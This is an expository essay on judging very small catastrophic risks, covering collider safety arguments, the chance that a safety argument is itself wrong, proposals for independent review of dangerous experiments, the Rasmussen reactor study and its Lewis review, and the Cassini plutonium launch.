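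Kent accepted that many thoughtful people found the asteroid test reasonable and that it deserved a longer answer than he gave. His objections show that the test cannot justify adding a risk. They are weaker against Calogero's version, in which the natural risk is only a starting point for choosing a much smaller number.

### When the argument itself is wrong

All these limits assume that someone can establish how small a risk is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a single calculation can't do this when the risk is very small. A safety report gives the probability of disaster assuming its reasoning is sound, so a full estimate must also account for the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

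Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. The laws of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

To estimate P(not A), Ord and his co-authors looked at how often journals retract papers. A study of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers. Suppose that a paper claims a yearly risk of 10^-15, Kent's second limit, and is as likely to be wrong as this rate suggests. Suppose also that if the paper is wrong, the yearly risk is one in a million. Then:

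P(X) = (10^-15 × 0.999937) + (10^-6 × 0.000063) ≈ 6.3 × 10^-11

The result is 63,000 times the risk that the paper claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the paper's own figure smaller would change almost nothing. Replacing 10^-15 in the formula with 10^-40, the figure that Johnson quotes from Mangano's Oxford talk, still gives 6.3 × 10^-11.

This one paper could meet Kent's limit only if P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the paper is wrong, were below 1.6 in 100 billion. Evidence for that would have to come from somewhere else, so the paper alone can't establish a risk as low as 10^-15.

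The retraction rate is a crude measure. It comes from biomedicine, and physics may be more reliable, but journals retract only some of the papers that contain serious errors. The MEDLINE study estimated that between one and ten papers in 1,000 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Those rates raise the answer in the example to between 10^-9 and 10^-8.

Errors can enter through the theory, the model built from it or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth's interior. The paper with the supernova bound needed about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the paper was meant to bound. Ord and colleagues also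 warned that people who want a particular answer are more likely to build a model that gives it, whether they are defending an experiment or protesting against it.

RHIC's safety case contained a flaw of this kind. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. The result was reassuring, but it depended on a complicated model of when planets formed. Even if it was right, the bound was 1,000 times too weak to meet Kent's second limit.

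### Pencils and unicorns

The security expert Schneier (2009) posted the abstract of *Probing the Improbable* on his blog under the title *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, and readers attacked it. One argued that if he published a proof that he would not be impaled by a pink unicorn, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of being impaled would still not be one in 10,000. He is right, and the paper's formula allows for this, because it multiplies the chance of a mistake by the chance of disaster given a mistake. But nobody knows how to measure that second number, as other readers complained.

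For the LHC, the result depends on how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without a substantial argument. A physicist who finds stable, dangerous black holes wildly implausible would put the chance far lower than that. With the one-in-a-million figure from the worked example, the LHC passes their test easily. The formula shows that a published probability is too small to take literally, but it can't by itself show that a machine is too dangerous to run.

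Another reader invented the "pencilet", a form of matter that would turn the universe into pencil if anyone dropped a pencil fast enough. He put the chance that physicists were wrong about it at one in 10,000, and the chance that pencilets existed if they were wrong at one in ten. He claimed that the expected deaths ran into the millions, though his numbers give 60,000. Ord and colleagues had already replied to this kind of example. Where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Strangelets are different because physicists had proposed them for independent reasons and could describe how they might grow. But there is no sharp line between the two cases, and someone still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to count.

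Several independent arguments together can meet a limit that one alone can't. If two arguments each have a 6.3-in-100,000 chance of failing, and fail independently, the chance that both fail is about 4 in a billion. Multiplying by the same one-in-a-million risk gives 4 × 10^-15, just above Kent's second limit, and a third such argument would bring the figure well below it. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes because its later arguments were meant to hold even if the earlier ones failed.

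Real arguments are rarely that independent. Calogero recalled an eminent colleague who wanted to multiply the probability from theory by the probability from cosmic rays. Calogero answered with the example of a box containing one black ball and one white ball. Theory and past draws both give a probability of one half for drawing the black ball, but that doesn't make the true probability a quarter. Two arguments can also share a mistaken assumption, which is more likely if the people making them were trained in the same theories and want the same result.

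No single safety paper could show that a risk is below 10^-15, let alone 10^-22, so the objection that Kent's stricter limits are unattainable is stronger than he acknowledged. His first limit is more realistic, but showing that a risk meets it would still take more than one good argument.

### Setting the limit beforehand

These difficulties don't affect Kent's main proposal, because it doesn't depend on any of his three numbers. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to find out well in advance whether the experiment could meet it. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in both debates. He thought the limit should reflect the majority's view of extinction, a matter on which physicists have no special authority.

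Calogero wanted laboratories to invest properly in risk assessment before they had spent too much on a project to easily consider cancelling it. Brookhaven's director requested a risk review in July 1999, when the collider was nearly finished.

A limit agreed early would also need an agreed way of estimating the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about threats to human survival or civilisation. They found that researchers often kept citing poorly made figures when more rigorous ones existed. If a developer could choose among such figures after the limit was fixed, it could still pick one that fell within the limit.

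Brookhaven had risk estimates before it looked for a standard to judge them by. The reviewers published their report in October 1999, and the CERN physicists released their supernova bound the same month. Kent cites a memo to Brookhaven's director, dated 17 February 2000, as an example of staff discussing whether the asteroid test could justify those bounds. By then the staff knew which numbers the test would have to accept, and the first collisions were only months away.

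## Proposals for independent review of dangerous experiments

Brookhaven's director chose the four reviewers of the laboratory's collider and set their task, and no law required him to ask anyone else. Kent, Calogero, Posner and Johnson each proposed a way to take some of this control away from the laboratory, though they disagreed about how much.

### What each proposal would change

Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help set the risk limit and check the experiment against it, both well before it began. Physicists would still analyze the physics, but in a passage that Johnson quotes, Kent argued that scientists who are not experts in risk analysis or public policy "cannot necessarily be relied on" to interpret the risk correctly.

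An early review leaves time to redesign or cancel a project, but it can miss risks that are identified later. Theorists realised only in 2001, when CERN was already building the LHC, that it might make black holes. A review that ended before construction would have missed the scenario that later caused most of the argument, so Kent's experts would have had to meet more than once.

Calogero proposed having two teams assess an experiment's safety. A blue team would try to reach an objective answer, while a red team, acting as devil's advocate, would make a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous using only sound scientific arguments. The blue team could then reply, perhaps by showing that the red team had needed too many far-fetched assumptions. The decision-makers would see the whole exchange, preferably with probabilities. Calogero regarded all the papers on RHIC's safety up to then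 as blue-team work, written in good faith but sometimes with too much concern for public relations.

He understood that the nuclear industry already did something similar, with the company planning a power station organising the blue team and the licensing authority organising the red one. He also thought that laboratories should spend more on studying risk, and said he would be disturbed if they spent less than a few percent of the cost of the experiment. For a $500 million collider, 3% would be $15 million. Brookhaven relied on four physicists, who finished in less than three months.

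In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner urged Congress to consider creating a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board. Hemel's review for Harvard's student newspaper, *The End of the World As We Know It?*, quotes Posner's view that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists". According to Kapusta's *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, the board would review all research projects in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and forbid any that created "an undue risk to human survival". The board, rather than the laboratories, would make the final decision and would have to judge how much risk was undue.

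Johnson argued that people should be able to sue a federal agency whose own research plausibly threatens an irreversible catastrophe, and that the judge should decide whether the risk is acceptable without deferring to the agency's opinion.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessors | Who pays | What they produce | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | Left open, but some must have no stake | Left open | A risk limit, then evidence on whether the experiment meets it | Society sets the limit in advance |
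| Calogero | The builder picks the blue team, the licensing authority the red | Left open | Two opposing analyses and a comparison | The laboratory, unless a government overrules it |
| Posner | The federal government | Taxpayers | A finding on whether the risk is undue | The board |
| Johnson | Each side picks its own experts | Each side | Evidence for and against, then a judgment | A judge |

### Why American agencies judge their own experiments

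In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and told it to regulate the safety of its own work. In 1974 Congress moved regulation of commercial nuclear power to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the research side, which became the Department of Energy, continued to regulate itself. According to Johnson, the department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes, let millions of gallons of waste get into groundwater and injected people with plutonium without their knowledge.

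In the 1990s a task force at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended outside regulation, which it said would "eliminate the inherent conflict of interest arising from self-regulation", but the proposal stalled. The commission also had an interest, because the proposal would have given it new powers.

Courts can stop a private company from endangering people. In 1946 a federal appeals court held that a judge should have stopped a coal company from removing underground pillars beneath a railway, because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But federal agencies have sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue them without the government's consent. Congress has given that consent in several laws, but Johnson explained in 2016 why none guarantees a hearing on a dangerous experiment.

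Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can overturn an agency's action if it is arbitrary, but not if it is "committed to agency discretion by law". The Supreme Court interpreted this exception narrowly in a 1971 case about a motorway through a park in Memphis. In later cases the justices gave more weight to how hard a decision would be to review, and the decision to run a collider is among the hardest to review. Johnson thinks a determined judge could still use the Act, but judges would not be required to.

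The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to claim compensation only after an injury, which is no use against a catastrophe. It also excludes claims about decisions that involve an agency's discretion. In 1987 an appeals court used this exclusion to reject claims from people who said that nuclear tests had injured them, and wrote that a court would be "ill-equipped to evaluate the judgments concerning safety". In 2012 another court applied it to an accident at a training exercise, where an employee of a government laboratory had used a winch to pull at the door of a wrecked car while a police bomb technician was leaning into the car. Since the exclusion covered the use of a winch, it almost certainly covers the decision to start a particle accelerator.

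Opponents of experiments have therefore usually relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to publish a statement of the environmental harm a major project might do but doesn't forbid the harm. When opponents of the Cassini spacecraft sued in 1997, the case did not depend on whether the launch was too dangerous. The judge found that NASA had considered the risks and that she could not "second guess the expertise of the federal agency".

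Johnson does not think Congress intended to leave this gap. Lawmakers were thinking about regulators and postal trucks when they passed the first two laws in the summer of 1946, just before government science expanded greatly.

### Can anyone disinterested judge the danger?

Calogero admitted that the people who know most about an experiment are often those who most want to see its results. Johnson adds that when a close-knit group has nearly all the relevant knowledge, it can control how people frame questions about risk. This is a problem for every proposal, including Johnson's, because someone suing a laboratory would have to find an expert willing to testify against it.

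Kent's position shows how hard it is to define an independent reviewer. His critique of the collider reviews thanked CERN for financial support and carried a CERN preprint number, which a laboratory normally gives to papers by its staff and visitors. He was independent of Brookhaven, which neither chose nor paid him. But a ban on reviewers who take the developer's money would have barred him from assessing CERN's collider, even though he was willing to criticise the bound that CERN's own physicists had published.

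He did have ties to others in the field. He thanked John Ellis, who later co-wrote CERN's safety review, for suggesting questions. The two critics did not work entirely separately either, since he had drawn Calogero's attention to the subject and read a draft of his paper.

Independence could mean being outside the field or simply having no stake in the answer. Kent's example favours the second meaning, because he understood the physics and still criticised work by his own funder's staff. But some of the errors he found took little physics to spot. A statistician could have seen that a one-in-500-million yearly risk does not make a collider safe for 500 million years. Without knowing how strangelets might behave, it was harder to spot the problem of strangelets that decay before they reach a star. A good panel would therefore include both people from outside the field and physicists with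 no part in the project.

Choosing reviewers from outside a laboratory doesn't guarantee a careful assessment. In 2005, Hemel, a student journalist, asked Harvard physicists about Posner's fears, and all of them dismissed the risk. John Huth, who chaired the department, called it "for all intents and purposes, zero". Gerald Gabrielse still relied on the Moon argument, five years after Brookhaven's reviewers had qualified it. A proper review would have given these physicists more time than an interview did, and a duty to answer criticism.

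Scientists also seem to notice the problem more easily in other fields. Calogero knew particle physicists who wanted the public to leave collider safety to them but thought molecular biologists' experiments with genes needed oversight.

### Appointing someone to find danger

The shortage of neutral experts is less of a problem for a red team, because its members don't have to be neutral. Their task gives them a reason to look for danger, which offsets other physicists' reasons to find none. This can work only if someone other than the laboratory appoints them and their colleagues don't punish them for doing the job well.

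Kapusta had more faith in how physicists already argue. As far as he knew, the two experimenters on Brookhaven's panel had never worked in the same collaboration, and the two theorists had never written a paper together. Physicists relish challenging each other's calculations, so he thought most of them would consider such a panel fair. But Posner's complaint was that all four reviewers either planned to take part in RHIC or wanted its results for their own theories, not that they were too close to each other.

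Kapusta also pointed out that each side in a legal dispute pushes its own view, and a side that argues badly can lose even if it was "right". He accepted that two opposing camps would make good sense to a lawyer or a layperson. If a laboratory appoints a team to argue that an experiment could destroy the Earth, the public may think physicists are divided when almost none of them believe it could, a further danger that Kapusta does not spell out. A clever team can also nearly always find assumptions under which a safety argument fails.

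The dispute over RHIC still supports Calogero's idea. Criticism from CERN's physicists and from outsiders made the published safety case more accurate, and it didn't prevent the collider from starting. Red and blue teams also have an advantage over a court, because they don't have to rule for one side. They can report that several unlikely things would all have to be true for an experiment to be dangerous, whereas a judge has to stop the machine or let it run.

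Experts are sometimes wrong about questions they consider settled. Johnson recalls that Fermi dismissed the chemist Ida Noddack's suggestion in 1934 that a uranium nucleus might split, and that Oppenheimer thought fission was theoretically impossible until a colleague showed him the signals on an oscilloscope. Johnson chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he doesn't count the times they were right. The examples justify asking someone to challenge the accepted view, but they don't show that the challenge is likely to succeed.

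### Would a review frighten people?

Appointing a panel can suggest that something is wrong. The *Sunday Times* article that spread the alarm about RHIC mentioned Brookhaven's committee, which was to investigate whether anything "could go disastrously wrong".

Calogero took this concern seriously. He thought that only a flat denial would calm people worried about the end of the world, but that a careful scientific paper should not make one, so an alarmed public might block good research. He still opposed playing down the danger, because scientists who avoid open argument are more likely to make mistakes, and people who catch them being evasive will stop trusting them. He suspected *Nature* of trying to manage public opinion when it rejected the CERN physicists' paper as not interesting enough for its readers. The journal later published a commentary on the same subject.

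Keeping a review private can also cause problems. In the 1970s, some physicists wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, might create a superdense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. According to Kapusta, a committee met privately for a day and a half in January 1978 and unanimously agreed that this would not happen. Its members included the laboratory's associate director for nuclear science and T. D. Lee, who had helped propose that such matter could exist. Their one-page report never circulated widely, and the laboratory could not find a copy when Kapusta asked for one.

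In 1993 two physicists mentioned these meetings "behind closed doors" in a magazine article. The FBI then listed the physicists as possible targets of the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists and others. No bomb reached them, but holding the meetings in secret had not prevented the story from creating a risk.

Posner's board might cause less alarm than a special panel because it would examine every project in a field, including those that worried nobody. This seems plausible because people are used to routine inspections, but they might react differently to a board that considers whether a project could end the world.

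### Judges, boards and physics

Calogero hoped that scientists would always have the most influence on these decisions, rather than "demagogues or charlatans or, at best, incompetent generalists". Judges are generalists, and Posner, himself a judge, thought that courts could not handle hard scientific questions unless more lawyers and judges were comfortable with them. He wanted law schools to train some. Kapusta called this a splendid idea but noted that the few law students with a scientific background almost always go into well-paid fields such as patent law.

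Johnson thinks generalist judges "may have surprising advantages". They have no careers in physics to protect, and they could apply his four tests without redoing the calculations. But a judge could not determine from a poor result on those tests whether the experiment was dangerous.

Sometimes reviewers need knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply. CERN's safety case relied partly on black holes evaporating, and Johnson points out that the LHC was one way to find out whether they evaporate. Neither a judge nor a panel of disinterested physicists could have removed that uncertainty beforehand.

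A government can abolish a review body whose work is unwelcome. Calogero describes a French committee on major risks, created by President Mitterrand, that could choose its own subjects and publish without permission. The committee looked into a plan to run a high-speed railway close to a nuclear power station. Soon afterwards, a single line in a budget bill abolished it, without explanation. Calogero suggests that this inquiry may have been the reason, though he has no proof. Congress could abolish Posner's board in the same way, but it can't easily remove a federal judge for an unwelcome ruling.

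An American board or court would still leave most of the people at risk out of the decision. Calogero asked whether it was fair that people outside the United States had no say about RHIC, but he didn't propose a world authority. For CERN, he preferred to leave the decision to the laboratory's leadership.

### Reviewers with nothing to gain

People who gain nothing from a dangerous experiment have little reason to allow it. Compton didn't tell the University of Chicago's president, Robert Hutchins, about the reactor there because he expected Hutchins to refuse permission. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, whom Johnson cites, Compton also reasoned that he shouldn't ask Hutchins, a lawyer, to judge a matter of nuclear physics.

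Reviewers have an incentive to refuse experiments, just as developers have an incentive to go ahead with them. A reviewer may be blamed for approving an experiment that ends in disaster, but nobody can show what was lost when a reviewer forbids a harmless one. Calogero worried that too much caution could hold back science, especially when the benefits of an experiment are purely scientific.

However, most of the people a collider might kill would gain little from it, so a reviewer with no stake in the research may weigh the risk much as they would. Caution that a physicist considers excessive may seem reasonable to those people. The disagreement is partly about how much the research is worth, which is a value judgement.

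Kent's and Calogero's proposals would give an overcautious reviewer less influence than Posner's. Their experts would estimate the risk and someone else would decide whether to accept it, while Posner's board would do both. Kent also wanted society to agree on a limit in advance, so a reviewer couldn't set a stricter one when the experiment came up.

A refusal doesn't have to end a project. If Hutchins had said no, the physicists could have looked for somewhere other than the middle of a city to build their reactor.

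## Outside reviews of nuclear reactors and plutonium-powered spacecraft

Colliders had never had the checks that Kent, Calogero, Posner and Johnson wanted, but other dangerous technologies had already had some outside review. In 1978 seven experts examined a government study of reactor accidents, and in 1997 a panel from several federal agencies examined the plutonium-powered Cassini probe before its launch. Neither group was fully independent. The reactor panel still persuaded the government to disown the study's best-known safety claim, while Cassini flew with the plutonium and the route that NASA had planned.

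### A promoter studies its own reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a report that put an upper bound on the harm from a large reactor accident but gave no probability. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an official history, Bartel (2016) recounts that some experts refused to estimate the probability because any number would suggest that it could be known. The predicted harm was alarming, and supporters of nuclear power spent years trying to overturn the result.

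In 1964 members of Congress pressed for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would reduce the predicted harm. But reactors had become larger, and the predicted harm increased. A contractor tried to put this in context by estimating the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10^-8 and 10^-16 a year. The lower figure means one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The commission recognised that these numbers were far too optimistic and did not publish the update.

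When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study instead. According to a later account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. They also needed advice for Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, the commission adviser who recruited the study's director, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

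The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was a self-assessment with an outside director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The report credits Rasmussen with "independent direction", but he was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, his team worked mainly at its headquarters, and Saul Levine, a member of its staff, ran the project from day to day.

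Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because its roles of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited the unfinished study. Levine also moved to the new commission and was its head of research by 1976. The split removed the institution's conflict of interest, but the reputations of the people who produced the study were still tied to it.

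### Event trees and fault trees

No large commercial reactor in the United States had melted down, so Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting past ones. They calculated it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, using two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with one failure and follows what could happen next, splitting in two wherever there are two possible outcomes. If a cooling pipe bursts, for example, the emergency cooling either works or fails. If it fails, the fuel melts, and the building around the reactor either holds in the radioactive material or lets it out.

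A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to its possible causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and that either of two pumps can then keep the fuel cool. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of a meltdown is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Now suppose that a mechanic sets up both pumps wrongly one time in 1,000. The chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, which makes a meltdown about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to leave out of a risk estimate because each pump's own record may look excellent.

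### Reactors and meteorites

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, the chance of a meltdown somewhere was one in 200 a year. They thought most meltdowns would kill nobody, because people would be exposed only if a large amount of radioactive material also escaped and the weather carried it towards them. The worst accident they reported had a probability of about one in a billion and would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards.

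The study's executive summary set these figures beside more familiar dangers.

| Event in the United States | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 |
| Explosion | 1 in 120 |
| Air crash | 1 in 2,000 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For reactors, the comparison counted only people who would die within about a year, but most deaths from a serious release would come later, from cancer. Elsewhere in the summary, Rasmussen's team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor would cause 170 cancer deaths a year. Over 30 years, that rate would add up to about 5,000 deaths, though the team expected the rate to fall. They presented the 170 deaths next to the 17,000 that the same population would normally suffer each year, which made the increase look small. A footnote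 explained that the graphs showed only early deaths, but a reader comparing the curves for reactors and meteorites could easily miss it.

The summary also put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, so the one-in-a-million figure could be as high as one in 200,000 or as low as one in five million.

Rasmussen's team did not claim to know how much risk was acceptable and wrote that "a broader segment of society" should decide. In its press release, however, the commission called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and said the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

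### What the Lewis group accepted and rejected

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the commission, complained that the study had been presented as more certain and complete than it was. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The commission instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the whole study.

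The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose past critics, past defenders and newcomers to review the Reactor Safety Study. Frank von Hippel came from Princeton, and Walter Loewenstein from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies. Harold Lewis, who chaired the group, wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence it. But the commission had publicly praised the study, and one reviewer, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the commission's research office in August 1978, a month before the group reported.

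The review was much harsher than these ties might suggest. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted the study's method and called the study a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. The study had already uncovered a valve problem that was the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with it.

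Lewis and his colleagues rejected the Rasmussen team's claim to precision. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the margins of error were "greatly understated", by an amount they couldn't estimate. Rasmussen's team had too little data on many parts, had dealt poorly with common-cause failures and had sometimes used the wrong statistics. Lewis and his colleagues did not object to expert judgement in itself, and pointed out that racetrack odds match the results remarkably well over time. But oddsmakers see thousands of races, whereas no one on Rasmussen's team had seen a large commercial reactor melt down.

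Experience alone could not fill the gap. The largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. With 95% confidence, that record shows only that the yearly chance is below about:

3 ÷ 300 = 1 in 100

Rasmussen's figure was 200 times lower, and the difference was based on calculation. In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a number well below the limit set by experience.

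Some of the errors overstated the risk. Rasmussen's team often adopted regulators' pessimistic assumptions and gave no credit for people's ability to improvise in an emergency. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that were important to safety. A fault tree can miss this kind of shared failure. The operators then made emergency repairs and shut the reactors down safely, which is the kind of improvisation the study had left out. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

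The reviewers were most critical of the executive summary, which most officials and members of the public read instead of the study. They thought it did not convey the full consequences of an accident or how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis later told the commissioners that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a real summary. The summary is the best evidence that the Atomic Energy Commission's interests affected the study, because it consistently left readers with a favourable impression even though some errors in the calculations overstated the risk and others understated it.

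The group also criticised how Rasmussen's team had answered outsiders. The team had received about 90 letters on its draft and had ignored or evaded some good points. The calculations were so hard to follow that few people could check them. But Lewis and colleagues complained about the critics too, since a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean anything anybody wrote, with or without evidence. Part of the commission's staff had responded with what the group called a "siege mentality", defending even an indefensible calculation.

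Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* disputed the verdict, arguing that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supported Lewis on the point he cared about most. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed with him about the uncertainty.

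### The commission's answer and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the commission accepted the criticism. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and it agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. From then on, anyone who requested the study would also get the Lewis report.

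The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to keep using fault trees to compare one accident with another, but not to base any decision mainly on the study's probabilities. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", but the commission, replying to a letter written that week, insisted that it had not withdrawn its support.

Disowning the number had little immediate effect on reactors. The commission's staff had searched their past decisions for uses of the study and found only three that needed another look, including one about the reliability of plants' direct-current power supplies. They also conceded that most of the commission's letters citing the study had not properly explained its uncertainty. The commission's lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) passed their survey to a licensing appeal board.

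Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The Lewis group also criticized the commission for not adjusting its research or its rules to reflect this finding, and this criticism turned out to be more urgent. Hendrie's policy statement did not repeat it, though the accompanying instructions told the staff to examine human factors.

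On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The main pumps in one cooling system failed, backup pumps did not work, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve was shut, but a small leak of cooling water continued through it for hours. The operators made the accident worse by mistakenly turning off pumps that the reactor needed.

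Rasmussen's team had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but not its sequence of events. Bartel also credits them with predicting that the reactor building would contain the damage. That is generous, because their summary said the containment would eventually fail after a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, the melted fuel stayed inside the steel reactor vessel.

The accident also tells us a little about the one-in-20,000 estimate. If American reactors comparable to those in the study had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, the expected number of meltdowns was:

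400 × 1/20,000 = 0.02

The chance of a meltdown by that date was only about 2% if the estimate was right, and about 10% if the true risk was five times higher. One accident, at a reactor of a different design from the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed, is too little evidence to show which was closer. In 1990 a larger study with 15 more years of data produced similar results and found the plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen had. Budnitz said in 2015 that the frequencies had been "more or less right". He had become a senior official at the commission, but he had also signed the report that criticised the frequencies.

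The Lewis group therefore quickly changed what the government claimed to know. It did not offer a better estimate, and its warning about small leaks and operators did not change practice before the accident. The accident restored support for the method that the controversy had nearly discredited, because regulators now wanted to know which small failures could combine into large ones, and fault trees were the best tool they had.

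### Cassini's plutonium

Cassini made electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238 because sunlight at Saturn is too weak for solar panels to be practical. Its generators were not reactors and could not explode or melt down, but there was a danger that the plutonium might become a fine dust. Plutonium-238's radiation cannot get through clothing, but a particle in the lungs can cause cancer.

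This had happened before. In April 1964 a navigation satellite carrying 2.2 pounds of plutonium failed to reach orbit, and its generator burned up in the atmosphere. The designers had intended this, thinking it better to spread the material around the world than to let it fall on one population. Scientists later found traces in soil from both hemispheres. Johnson scaled down NASA's prediction for Cassini, which was 5,000 deaths from 72.3 pounds:

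5,000 × 2.2 ÷ 72.3 ≈ 152 deaths

Nobody could identify those people among the far larger number who die of cancer anyway. Johnson contrasts these deaths with a 2012 NASA fact sheet stating that no member of the public had ever been injured in a NASA launch. He treats the 1964 satellite as NASA's, but it belonged to a Navy programme, so it doesn't contradict NASA's claim. The accident still shows how a developer could cause many deaths without ever seeing evidence of them.

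After 1964, engineers sealed the plutonium in hardened pellets meant to survive a launch accident. NASA put the chance of such an accident with Cassini at between one in 1,100 and one in 476, depending on the phase of flight. But Cassini was also due to gain speed by flying within 500 miles of the Earth's surface in 1999, at 42,300 miles per hour. NASA admitted that the pellets would not survive if the probe hit the atmosphere that fast. The safety of the flyby therefore depended almost entirely on the claim that the chance of re-entry was below one in a million.

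Outside scientists mostly criticized NASA's estimates of the number of deaths. The physicist Michio Kaku thought 200,000 was a fairer figure, and said of NASA's estimates that "many of these numbers are simply made up". John Gofman, a biologist, suggested up to a million deaths, and Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist, suggested 40 million. The table shows each figure multiplied by NASA's limit on the probability, and separately by a probability ten times higher.

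| Source of the estimate | Deaths if Cassini burned up | Expected deaths at 1 in 1,000,000 | Expected deaths at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Kaku | 200,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gofman | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Sternglass | 40,000,000 | 40 | 400 |

Cassini comfortably meets Kent's requirement of well under one expected death if we use NASA's own figures, even if the agency's probability estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, but it would not meet that requirement if we used Gofman's figures.

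### Three in a trillion

The estimated probability of re-entry deserved at least as much attention as the estimated deaths. NASA put the chance of re-entry at 3 in a trillion from software errors and 7 in 10 billion from a mistake in designing the navigation. Together these make up less than a thousandth of the one-in-a-million limit. The software figure amounts to one re-entry in more than 300 billion flybys. No one had the experience to support such a number, and the chance that the argument behind it was wrong must have been far greater.

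Johnson treats the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as the unwritten epilogue to the Cassini controversy. NASA launched the orbiter fourteen months after Cassini and lost it because of a mix-up over units. He suspects that if the orbiter had failed before Cassini's flyby, the public would have pressed NASA to reconsider.

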